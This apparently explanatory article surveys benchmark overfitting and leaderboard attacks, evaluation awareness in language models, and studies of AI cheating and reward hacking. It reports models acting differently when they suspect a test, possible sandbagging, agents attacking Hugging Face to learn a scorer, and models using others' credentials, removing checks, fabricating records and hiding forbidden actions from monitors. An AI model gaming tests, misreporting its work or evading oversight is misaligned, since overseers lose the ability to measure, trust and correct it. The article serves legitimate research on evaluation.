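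In the proofs, an attacker knows the population but not which n examples the organizer drew. The attacker builds questions from a fingerprinting code, a tool for tracing pirated films and software to the buyers who leaked them. The answers to these questions reveal which examples are in the sample. Encryption keeps the organizer's algorithm from reading a question's values on examples outside the sample. Once the attacker has identified nearly the whole sample, they can easily find a question on which the sample misrepresents the population.

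When each example has on the order of n² attributes, even unlimited computing power doesn't help. For examples with fewer attributes, the 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues gives a method that can answer exponentially many questions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

These are worst cases, and real developers don't know the population. The 2014 paper also gives an efficient method for developers who rarely use earlier answers to choose new questions. If the questions come in r rounds, and developers use earlier answers only to choose each new round, the number of examples needed grows with r times log k, so it depends mainly on how often they react to the answers.

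In all these theorems, the true value is the average over the population the test was drawn from. Protecting a hidden test from overfitting therefore does not correct flaws in the labels, such as a bias toward long answers.

### Leaderboards that report only clear improvements

A leaderboard only needs an accurate record of the best score so far, not an accurate score for every submission. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm uses this to avoid the n² limit. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01, a team can see at most about 100 improvements, however many times it submits.

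For scores between 0 and 1 and independently drawn test examples, the error in the reported best score is at most on the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

whatever strategy the developer uses. For a fixed error, the test set therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n).

Blum and Hardt also adapted the coin-flip attack to the Ladder, and the error was no larger than luck alone would produce. They then replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions, and the Ladder's ranking nearly matched Kaggle's.

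The version with one Ladder per team assumes that nobody opens extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant has M accounts, keeping the error within ε takes on the order of M/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder per rank to avoid this. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports another weakness, which causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

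Many leaderboards for language models also report separate scores for different tasks, which weakens the Ladder's protection. A submission that isn't the best overall may be the best under some weighting of the tasks. This means many more submissions produce new information. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that must report the best score accurately under every weighting. With a fixed number of tasks, the required test size still grows with log k, but in the worst case it also grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Once there are more than some constant times log k tasks, the required test size grows with √k again.

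Researchers tested this with an attack on four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router that sent each question at random to one of two existing language models. A final router combined the successful routers by majority vote. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others.

| Average over four benchmarks | Only new overall records shown | Task scores shown for submissions that no earlier one dominated |
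|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and fresh test data (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Trials in which the attacker falsely came first | 49% | 95% |

The attack shows that the weakness exists, but Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into it.

### What happened to real tests

Researchers had reused the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percent lower on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 percent lower on the new ImageNet test, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each point gained on an old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one.

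Reuse was probably not the main reason for the drop. If it had been, later models should have gained less on the new tests, because their developers had more old scores to learn from, but these models gained more. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. Even so, the old scores overstated how well models would do on new images.

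Kaggle contests allow a direct check for overfitting, because Kaggle ranks teams on a public leaderboard during the contest and on separate hidden data at the end. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited gaps between the two sets of results as clear evidence of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues later examined more than a hundred competitions and found little overfitting. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the public scores predicted the final ranking remarkably well.

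Deliberate tuning hurt one team in a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Out of nearly 2,000 participants, it placed first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking.

### Why ordinary developers overfit so little

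Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. This would not apply to an attacker, who would use every score.

Similarity between models may also allow a hidden test to be reused for longer. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classifiers make very similar predictions, which reduces the effect of chance on the gap between their scores. If two models agree on 85 percent of 4,000 examples, chance typically moves that gap by no more than 0.6 points, compared with 1.1 points for two random answer sheets, which agree on half the questions. But an attacker could submit models that are not similar.

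A third explanation is that tests with many possible labels leak less. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that with n test examples, m classes and k submissions, the false gain is at most on the order of the larger of √(k log n/(mn)) and k/n. For yes-or-no questions, it can reach √(k/n). With 50,000 images and 1,000 submissions, the limit for 1,000 classes is about 0.02, while the gain on yes-or-no questions can reach about 0.14, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. An attacker can undo much of this advantage by narrowing the options, as the routers that Allouah and Duchi used did by choosing between two existing models' answers to each question.

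In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose that successful research strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details of the test. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from a hidden validation set. Scores on the validation set stayed close to scores on untouched data. A new agent given only the training data and a 32-token summary of the strategy matched the original result or came within 5 percent of it in 38 of 41 cases. Agents did as well when they learned only whether each model beat the previous best.

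The theoretical guarantee behind this explanation is loose. With 5,000 validation examples, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 32-token summary, it limits overfitting only to about 20 percentage points, so the evidence for the explanation has to come from the experiments.

Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs." In some of these runs, they made the validation sets smaller or added label noise to encourage memorization. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on untouched data. Agents often trained on the validation examples. New agents given only a 128-token summary could not reproduce the advantage in any of the 38 cases, so this check can expose overfitting. It also flagged 6 of the other 64 checkpoints.

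The experiment changed both the instructions and the access, so it doesn't show how far an agent could get by exploiting scores alone. But the coin-flip attack needs only scores, and an automated system can make thousands of submissions more easily than a person can.

### Private trials and contaminated training data

Developers can also gain by hiding their failed attempts. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people vote between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On an Elo-type scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 percent of the votes between them.

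Some of that gain could be legitimate, since the best-scoring version may be better. But the paper's own experiment on the real leaderboard showed that a company could gain even by submitting identical or nearly identical versions. This is best-of-n selection on a noisy score. Publishing every result, or scoring the chosen version again on new votes, would remove the advantage that comes from luck.

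None of the protections in this section work against contamination, which is the presence of test material in a model's training data. The theorems assume that a developer learns about the hidden examples only through the scores. A model trained on the answers can use them on its first submission, and neither noise nor the Ladder would prevent this. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their agents might have memorized some validation data. The agents' gradual improvement is evidence against memorization, but a stronger test would use data collected after the model's training ended.

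## Do AI systems work out what is being measured?

A language model reads every question on a test and can reason about why someone is asking, so keeping the scores and answers secret doesn't hide the test from it.

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating it as several partly related phenomena, because the evidence doesn't fit a single property that a model has or lacks. A model may recognize a test without knowing what it measures, and it may guess what the test measures without acting differently.

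A short calculation shows why recognition alone does no damage. Suppose a model correctly identifies a share q of tests and mistakes a share f of real uses for tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it thinks it is in a test and at rate b when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then

rate in real use − rate in tests = (q − f)(b − a).

Suppose a model takes 70 percent of tests (q) and 15 percent of real uses (f) to be tests. If it misbehaves 2 percent of the time when it thinks it is being tested (a) and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't (b), it misbehaves in 4.4 percent of tests and 8.8 percent of real uses. The test is accurate if the model behaves the same either way (a = b), even if it recognizes every test, or if it can't tell tests from real use (q = f). The rate a can change from one test to the next, depending on what the model thinks each test measures, and can even exceed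 b.

### Telling tests from real use

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models can tell tests from real use, in a study from the MATS research program and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split equally among chat tests, real chats, tests of agents and real work by agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. Nine models judged whether each transcript came from a test, and two people did the same for comparison.

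The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts, where people scored 0.996. Scores were lower on chats, at 0.71 to 0.77 for the best models and 0.81 for people.

The models were also good at identifying a test's purpose. When the prompt stated that the transcript came from a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose 93 percent of the time and GPT-4o 89 percent. Without that statement, Claude was right 84 percent of the time. With open-ended questions and no hint, it was right nearly half the time.

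These results show what models can do when asked, but not that they consider whether they are being tested when no one asks. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests, and half of the transcripts were tests, a far higher share than in normal use. Suppose a model identifies 90 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real uses for tests. If half of all interactions are tests, nine out of ten of its "test" labels are correct. If only one interaction in 1,000 is a test, fewer than one in 100 of those labels is correct. A model that behaved well whenever it labelled an interaction a test would then also behave well in a tenth of its real work.

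The models in that study are now old, and newer ones seem to recognize tests more readily. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

### The fear that models only look safe

The usual worry is that a model behaves better in tests than elsewhere. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which The Decoder describes in *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

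The training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. The researchers then edited the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about testing and less common when they added them. Since the task stayed the same, this is evidence that a model's apparent belief that it is being tested affects its behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, where models have less reason to suspect a test.

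Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that a model could "sandbag", or temporarily lower its performance, on tests of dangerous capabilities, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might do this because someone instructed it to, or because looking less capable improved its chances of deployment or reduced the monitoring it faced. Anthropic presents this as a possibility, so the report is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes what a model believes.

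Other experiments have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that models that mention tests more often tend to behave more safely. But it also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who artificially raised or lowered models' awareness of tests and found that the size and direction of the effects varied between models.

### Six models that did worse in the test

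Hsu and Arnesen (2026), who work on alignment at OpenAI, studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared each model's success rate in a safety test with its success rate in real situations that called for a similar decision.

All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to the news site Infobae. It reports that the test measured respect for warnings and that the real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models noticed the difference between the settings. Depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

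Success in the test varied with what the model thought the test was for:

| Attempts in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model guessed that the test measured respect for warnings | 61.3% |
| Model guessed that it measured resistance to injected instructions | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

An injected instruction is text that an attacker plants in a web page or file, hoping that an agent will obey it. A safe agent ignores such text but takes genuine warnings seriously, and many of those also appear in files and tool outputs. A model that mistook a genuine warning for an injected instruction would probably ignore it, and so fail a test of heeding warnings while trying to pass a test of resisting injections.

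The table can't show that the guess caused the failure, because some warnings may have been clearer, making both the purpose and the right response easier to see. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Success rose substantially when they told it the correct objective and fell substantially when they told it the wrong one.

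This is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can change behavior. However, correctly telling the agent that the test is about respecting warnings also gives it a strong hint to respect the next one. The agent's own guess about the purpose may have a smaller effect.

Announcing the evaluation had no detectable effect, but this result is less informative than it looks. The models already mentioned an evaluation in most test cases, so the announcement added little information. A stronger experiment would make the models believe that the same tasks were real and test whether success rose.

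Wrong guesses probably don't explain the whole gap either. The gap was 37.4 points for one model and at least 10.2 for each of the others, so it averaged at least 14.7 across the six. If the overall success rate of 46.1 percent weights the models equally, their average success rate in real use was at least 60.8 percent. Attempts with a correct guess succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, which is at best about the same as in real use and may be much lower. Harder test cases could explain the rest of the gap. Infobae reports that the researchers caution that the test cases only approximately match real ones and that six models are a small sample.

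### Why this complicates the usual fear

Hsu and Arnesen found that tests can also make models look less safe than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* discusses this result and warns that evaluation awareness can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate misbehavior in real use. If tests always made models look safer, developers could allow for the error by requiring a margin of safety, but a fixed correction won't work if the direction of the error depends on what each model guesses is being measured.

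The finding is compatible with the older experiments on covert actions, because both fit a simple account in which a model tries to do what it thinks the test rewards. The model looks safer than it is when it guesses correctly, and less safe when it guesses wrongly. If that account is right, future models that guess better would make fewer of the mistakes that lowered these scores, and the usual worry that models look safer in tests than they are would return.

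Developers who train or select models by such a test also face a problem, because the score rewards correctly guessing the test's purpose along with good conduct. If a new version scores higher, it may respect warnings more, or it may only be better at recognizing that the test is about warnings. In the second case, the test would be a worse proxy for good conduct in later versions than in the first.

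Still, OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. With only six models, this is modest evidence that a test can misstate the level of misbehavior and yet rank models roughly correctly.

### Agents that studied the scorer

A system may also try to learn how its work will be graded, whether or not it thinks the situation is artificial. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call reasoning about grading or oversight "metagaming". In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, they report that it increased during training aimed only at making a model more capable.

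The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the scorer worked "rather than stealing answer keys."

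The difference matters for anyone who relies on hidden answers, because understanding the scorer could help an agent with every task it marks, whereas a stolen answer helps with only one. Keeping the scorer secret also gave the agents something to investigate, and they acted on their beliefs about what it checked even though some of those beliefs were wrong.

The investigators' conclusion about motive is a judgment based on a very large record. They had only six days at OpenAI, over several visits, and depended on the company for data. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their datasets were missing a small part of the activity. Kumari points out that OpenAI's own disclosure does not explicitly conclude that the models recognized a test. Hugging Face was a real company, and an agent can know that its work will be scored without believing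 that the systems around it are fake.

In other cases too, a model may behave worse when it believes it is being graded. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them malformed. The resulting model cheated on graded tasks but still refused harmful requests from ordinary users. The researchers could get it to do some of the things it normally refused when the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was plainly visible. Since they set out to produce a badly trained model, the experiment shows that this pattern is possible but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

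### Awareness that models don't mention

Most measurements of evaluation awareness count the remarks that models write about being tested. Developers usually have another language model read the transcripts and flag these remarks, so the results depend heavily on that judge's instructions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) has its judge give 10 points out of 10 if a model says it is in a test and explains how it knows, and at least 7 if it explains that it is playing a role or taking part in fiction. A remark counts even if it appears in only one of several versions of a conversation, because the model may have had the same suspicion in the others without writing it down.

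The rates vary widely between studies. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models mentioned an evaluation in less than 5 percent of cases in every condition tested. The models that Hsu and Arnesen tested did so in more than half of cases. The studies used different models, tasks and rules for counting a remark, so a rate from one study is weak evidence of how aware a model is in another.

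A low rate of remarks about being tested is hard to interpret on its own. If a model recognizes a share q of tests and says so in a share s of those, the measured rate is q × s. A rate of 5 percent could come from a model that recognizes 5 percent of tests and always says so, or from one that recognizes half of them and says so a tenth of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware.

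Beam's developers compare how often the language model mentions tests in safety evaluations and in real traffic. A much higher rate in an evaluation suggests that the evaluation is contrived. The two rates were similar except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. This comparison is more useful than a single rate, provided the model is equally forthcoming in both settings.

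*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints to its Python code in evaluations but not in real use. Type hints are harmless notes about what kind of data a program expects. If the model adds them without mentioning an evaluation, it has probably recognized the test without saying so. Ordinary models don't have this marker, so the trained model can help researchers test their methods but can't directly show how much awareness a commercial model leaves unstated.

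Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognize evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that Anthropic calls its methods for measuring this imperfect. The stated rate, s, is itself a proxy, and optimizing it is risky because training a model to remark on tests less often could lower s and leave q unchanged. The evaluations would then look more realistic without having improved.

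### Making tests more like real use

Models' guesses about whether they are being tested matter much less if they can't distinguish tests from real work. According to Kumari, Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools using a copy of the project's files and a record of what the real tools returned.

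OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed evaluation awareness about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations. The simulations also predicted how often models would misbehave. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these predictions were more accurate than the previous real-world rate in 8 of 11 comparisons, and more accurate than a set of challenging prompts in all 4. There were few comparisons, and a method with no advantage would be more accurate in at least 8 of 11 about 11 percent of the time.

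*How we measure alignment* says that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Even a task from real use can be recognizable as a test if the simulated tools behave inconsistently. Developers may therefore need to build a better simulation for each new model and check again that its results match real use.

A convincing simulation also covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring limited access. The new tests can detect the same failures in later models, but OpenAI built them only after the first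 model had failed in real work.

Monitoring real use doesn't depend on realistic tests, and Anthropic keeps it as a separate line of evidence. But it is slow to reveal rare failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 interactions, a developer needs to watch about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI adds that monitors can miss misbehavior, that safeguards may block an action before anyone learns what the model would have done, and that its employees' work may not resemble other people's.

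OpenAI searches for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for by giving auditing agents a lot of computing power and having them vary the tasks until a model misbehaves. These audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors look for conditions that produce failures, the audits show what a model can do but not how often it would do it in ordinary use.

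## Can revision stay ahead of the optimizer?

Audits like OpenAI's help only if the developer then changes something, often the measure. The developer trains a system, looks for ways it scores well without doing what people want, corrects the measure and trains again. This process can work even if the measure has flaws at every stage, provided people fix each one before it does much harm.

Suppose the optimizer needs 30 days to find a new exploit after each correction, and people need 30 days to notice the exploit and correct the measure. The optimizer then exploits the measure half the time. If each correction also blocks related exploits, so that the next one takes twice as long to find, the fifth takes 480 days and the share of time spent exploiting the measure drops to about 6 percent. If each correction blocks only the exploit that prompted it, the share stays at half until the exploits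 run out. It also stays at half if corrections double the search time but the optimizer becomes twice as fast between rounds. The outcome therefore depends on how fast people notice failures, how many related exploits each correction blocks, and the resources each side needs for another round.

### Retraining the reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace the use of this loop for language models to a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues. Bai's team found its reward models unreliable on high-scoring answers and attributed this to a lack of such answers in the training data. The team collected new comparisons, retrained the reward model, and trained the language model again from its original starting point.

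Wolf and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment over four such rounds. In each round, the current 410-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a small reward model on these choices and then optimized the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, language models that restarted from the original version kept a positive gold score even after moving far from it. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains shrank after the third, and a small decline in the gold score remained after the fourth.

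Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but the amount of training grows each round. Round k trains on k batches, so ten rounds take 55 batches of training instead of ten. Training on only the newest batch used no more data than the first round and still prevented the collapse. New comparisons therefore help partly by covering the answers the language model now writes, not just by adding data.

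Correcting the measure did not repair a language model that had already exploited it. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead of restarting, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. So if a developer detects exploitation late, a better measure may not undo the damage unless the developer has kept an earlier copy of the model.

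The experiment's setup made revision easier in two ways. The gold model supplied the labels, so the corrections were based directly on the true goal and missed no bad answers. The optimizer was also no stronger in the fourth round than in the first. The results show that corrections can accumulate when optimization pressure is constant, which is easier than keeping up with growing pressure.

### Go programs and new attackers

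Attackers of Go programs improved between rounds. KataGo plays Go better than the best humans, but researchers trained an attacker that beat it with a "cyclic" strategy, which relies on KataGo misjudging ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo's developers responded by starting some of its training games from such positions. They added more as online players found new versions, until these games made up a few tenths of a percent of the training.

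*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the retrained program defended well against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues, who had built that attacker, then trained it further. It won 47 percent of its games against a version of the program from May 2023. By May 2024, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this defensive training, but a new attacker still won 56 percent of its games. A human expert could reproduce the attacks.

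The two percentages don't form a trend, because the attackers differed and KataGo searched 16 times as many positions per move in the later games. The extra search should have helped KataGo, which makes the 56 percent more striking. Slow detection doesn't explain the failure, because a lost game is obvious immediately. The corrections stopped one cyclic attacker but were too narrow to stop the next. As with the broken image defenses, success against a known attack was weak evidence about new ones. Devoting more than a few tenths of a percent of the training games to defense might have worked better, and the win rates don't measure the resources each side used.

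### When new test cases stop helping

A dynamic benchmark applies the same loop to test data. People find cases the current model gets wrong, add them to the data, and train the next model. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt prove that progress can stall after three rounds. They assume that each new model reaches a fixed error rate on the data collected so far, with no guarantee about which cases it gets wrong, and that the models decide the final answer by majority vote.

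To illustrate the construction, suppose there are 1,000 equally common cases and each model can be wrong on 10 percent of whatever data it trains on. The first model is wrong on 100 cases, which people collect. The second is wrong on only 10 of those, but also on 90 new cases. The third is wrong on the same 10 and on 90 cases that both earlier models got right. At most one model is wrong on any case outside the shared 10, so the majority vote is wrong on 1 percent of all cases, compared with 10 percent for the first model alone.

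A fourth model can be wrong on the same 10 cases and 90 new ones. Those 10 cases make up only a tenth of each set of failures, so the model still meets the 10 percent standard. The vote's error rate stays at 1 percent, and in this example eight more models can repeat the pattern. Training one model on just the 10 cases wouldn't correct the vote on them, because the earlier models would outvote it.

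This is a worst case, and real models might not repeat exactly the same mistakes. But current language models make correlated errors, so some version of it is plausible. Wolf and colleagues also saw gains shrink after three rounds, but this is probably a coincidence, since their best method retrained a single reward model on all the data and used no vote.

### Do newer AI systems game their measures less?

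If revision were staying ahead of optimization, newer AI systems should game their measures less than older ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this pattern in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. A language model reviewed each run for cheating, and AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

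The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent. The rate was 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's models had lower rates, with 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks training methods matter a great deal. With 475 runs, chance alone can move a rate by about 3 points in either direction. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences between OpenAI's models are too small to establish whether they got better or worse.

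*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tested nine agents on ten kinds of task. Most tasks contain a planted clue to material that an honest worker wouldn't use, such as another job candidate's answer. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

Excluding sycophancy, which Phan and colleagues score differently, the average rate fell from 48.8 percent for Claude Opus 5 to about 11 percent for Opus 5.5. For Grok it hardly changed, from 86.4 percent in version 4.6 to about 85 percent in version 4.7. On four tasks they used to compare generations, the average rose from about 56 percent for GPT-5 to about 61 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and from about 14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 85 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and used fewer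 of those they found, so part of the increase comes from better searching.

Newer models from one company may cheat much less than its older ones, while another company's newer models cheat as often as before or more. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

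Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs a tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, rates across 25 scenarios ran from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Three models have published rates on both this test and CheatBench:

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
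|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

### Why the rates are not comparable

AISI, CheatBench and Gray Swan count different things, so their figures don't show that cheating fell from 14 percent in AISI's tests to 0.8 percent in Gray Swan's. AISI counts attempts to break a task's rules or leave its scope. CheatBench also counts violations of expectations that the prompt only implies, such as copying from a colleague during a work test. Gray Swan's test counts high scores obtained without completing the task, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

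The tasks also differ in how much incentive they give a model to cheat. In one CheatBench task, the agent has to count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, but the checker accepts only a planted wrong number, so an honest agent keeps failing. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring function on the second set.

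Small changes in wording can also have large effects. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompts, GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell from 47.4 to 2.8 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9 to 58.9 percent, and it rose slightly when they told the model to do its own work. The software that connects a model to its tools also matters. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases with its developer's software and 96.6 percent with a general-purpose alternative.

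### Two readings of a low rate

A low rate of gaming on a test may mean that the model has learned to avoid gaming in general. Or it may have learned only to avoid gaming the known kinds of test, and would still game a measure that looked different. A new test can help distinguish these cases. If a model's gaming rate falls from 50 to 5 percent on an old test, a rate of 8 percent on a new test of similar difficulty suggests that the developers' correction generalized, while 45 percent suggests that it didn't.

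Opus 5.5 provides some evidence of generalization. CheatBench was new when Phan and colleagues tested the model, so Anthropic is unlikely to have trained on it, and the model also did well on Gray Swan's scenarios. But developers can train on similar traps without seeing the ones in a test. The improvement was also uneven. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories but opened forbidden proofs in 62 percent of the mathematics tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 percent of board games but in every knowledge-work task.

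The effect of telling GPT-6 Astra "Don't cheat!" also suggests narrow learning. The model mostly follows the rule when someone states it but often ignores it when the situation only implies it. A test with explicit rules would therefore make the model look more honest than it is in ordinary work, where people rarely list everything they don't want.

The researcher Dean Valentine reported in September 2026 that Astra and Fable still cheat on simple variants of tests from 2025, which supports the second reading. In one of them, the agent plays chess and can secretly consult a chess engine. Phan and colleagues repeated this test and found that Astra used the engine in 90 percent of games and Fable in 30 percent. When they changed one sentence in the prompt so that it no longer asked the agents to beat the best chess programs, the rates fell to 15 percent and zero. So some of the apparent cheating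 may have come from confusion about what the task allowed, although each figure is based on only 20 games.

Suspecting a test did not seem to make agents more honest. They cheated in 74.6 percent of the CheatBench runs in which they said they suspected an honesty test, compared with 62.3 percent of the other runs. This is weak evidence about any single model, because the agents that cheat most may also voice such suspicions most often.

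For Opus 5.5, partial generalization seems the better explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent is harder to interpret because 25 scenarios are a small sample. If a model never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, it could still cheat every time in as many as 11 percent of similar scenarios, at a 95 percent confidence level.

These rates also depend on someone noticing the cheating. AISI found that models, when asked, described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent of cases. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that training may accidentally teach models to evade the systems that monitor them. If so, a falling rate could mean that detection is getting worse.

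### Automating the corrections

AI can speed up correction too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten known failures out of small language models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the scores to try again, for up to 48 hours.

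For each failure, the agents optimized three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues computed, for each benchmark, the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training closed. They combined these fractions so that failing to improve on any one benchmark made the combined score zero. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

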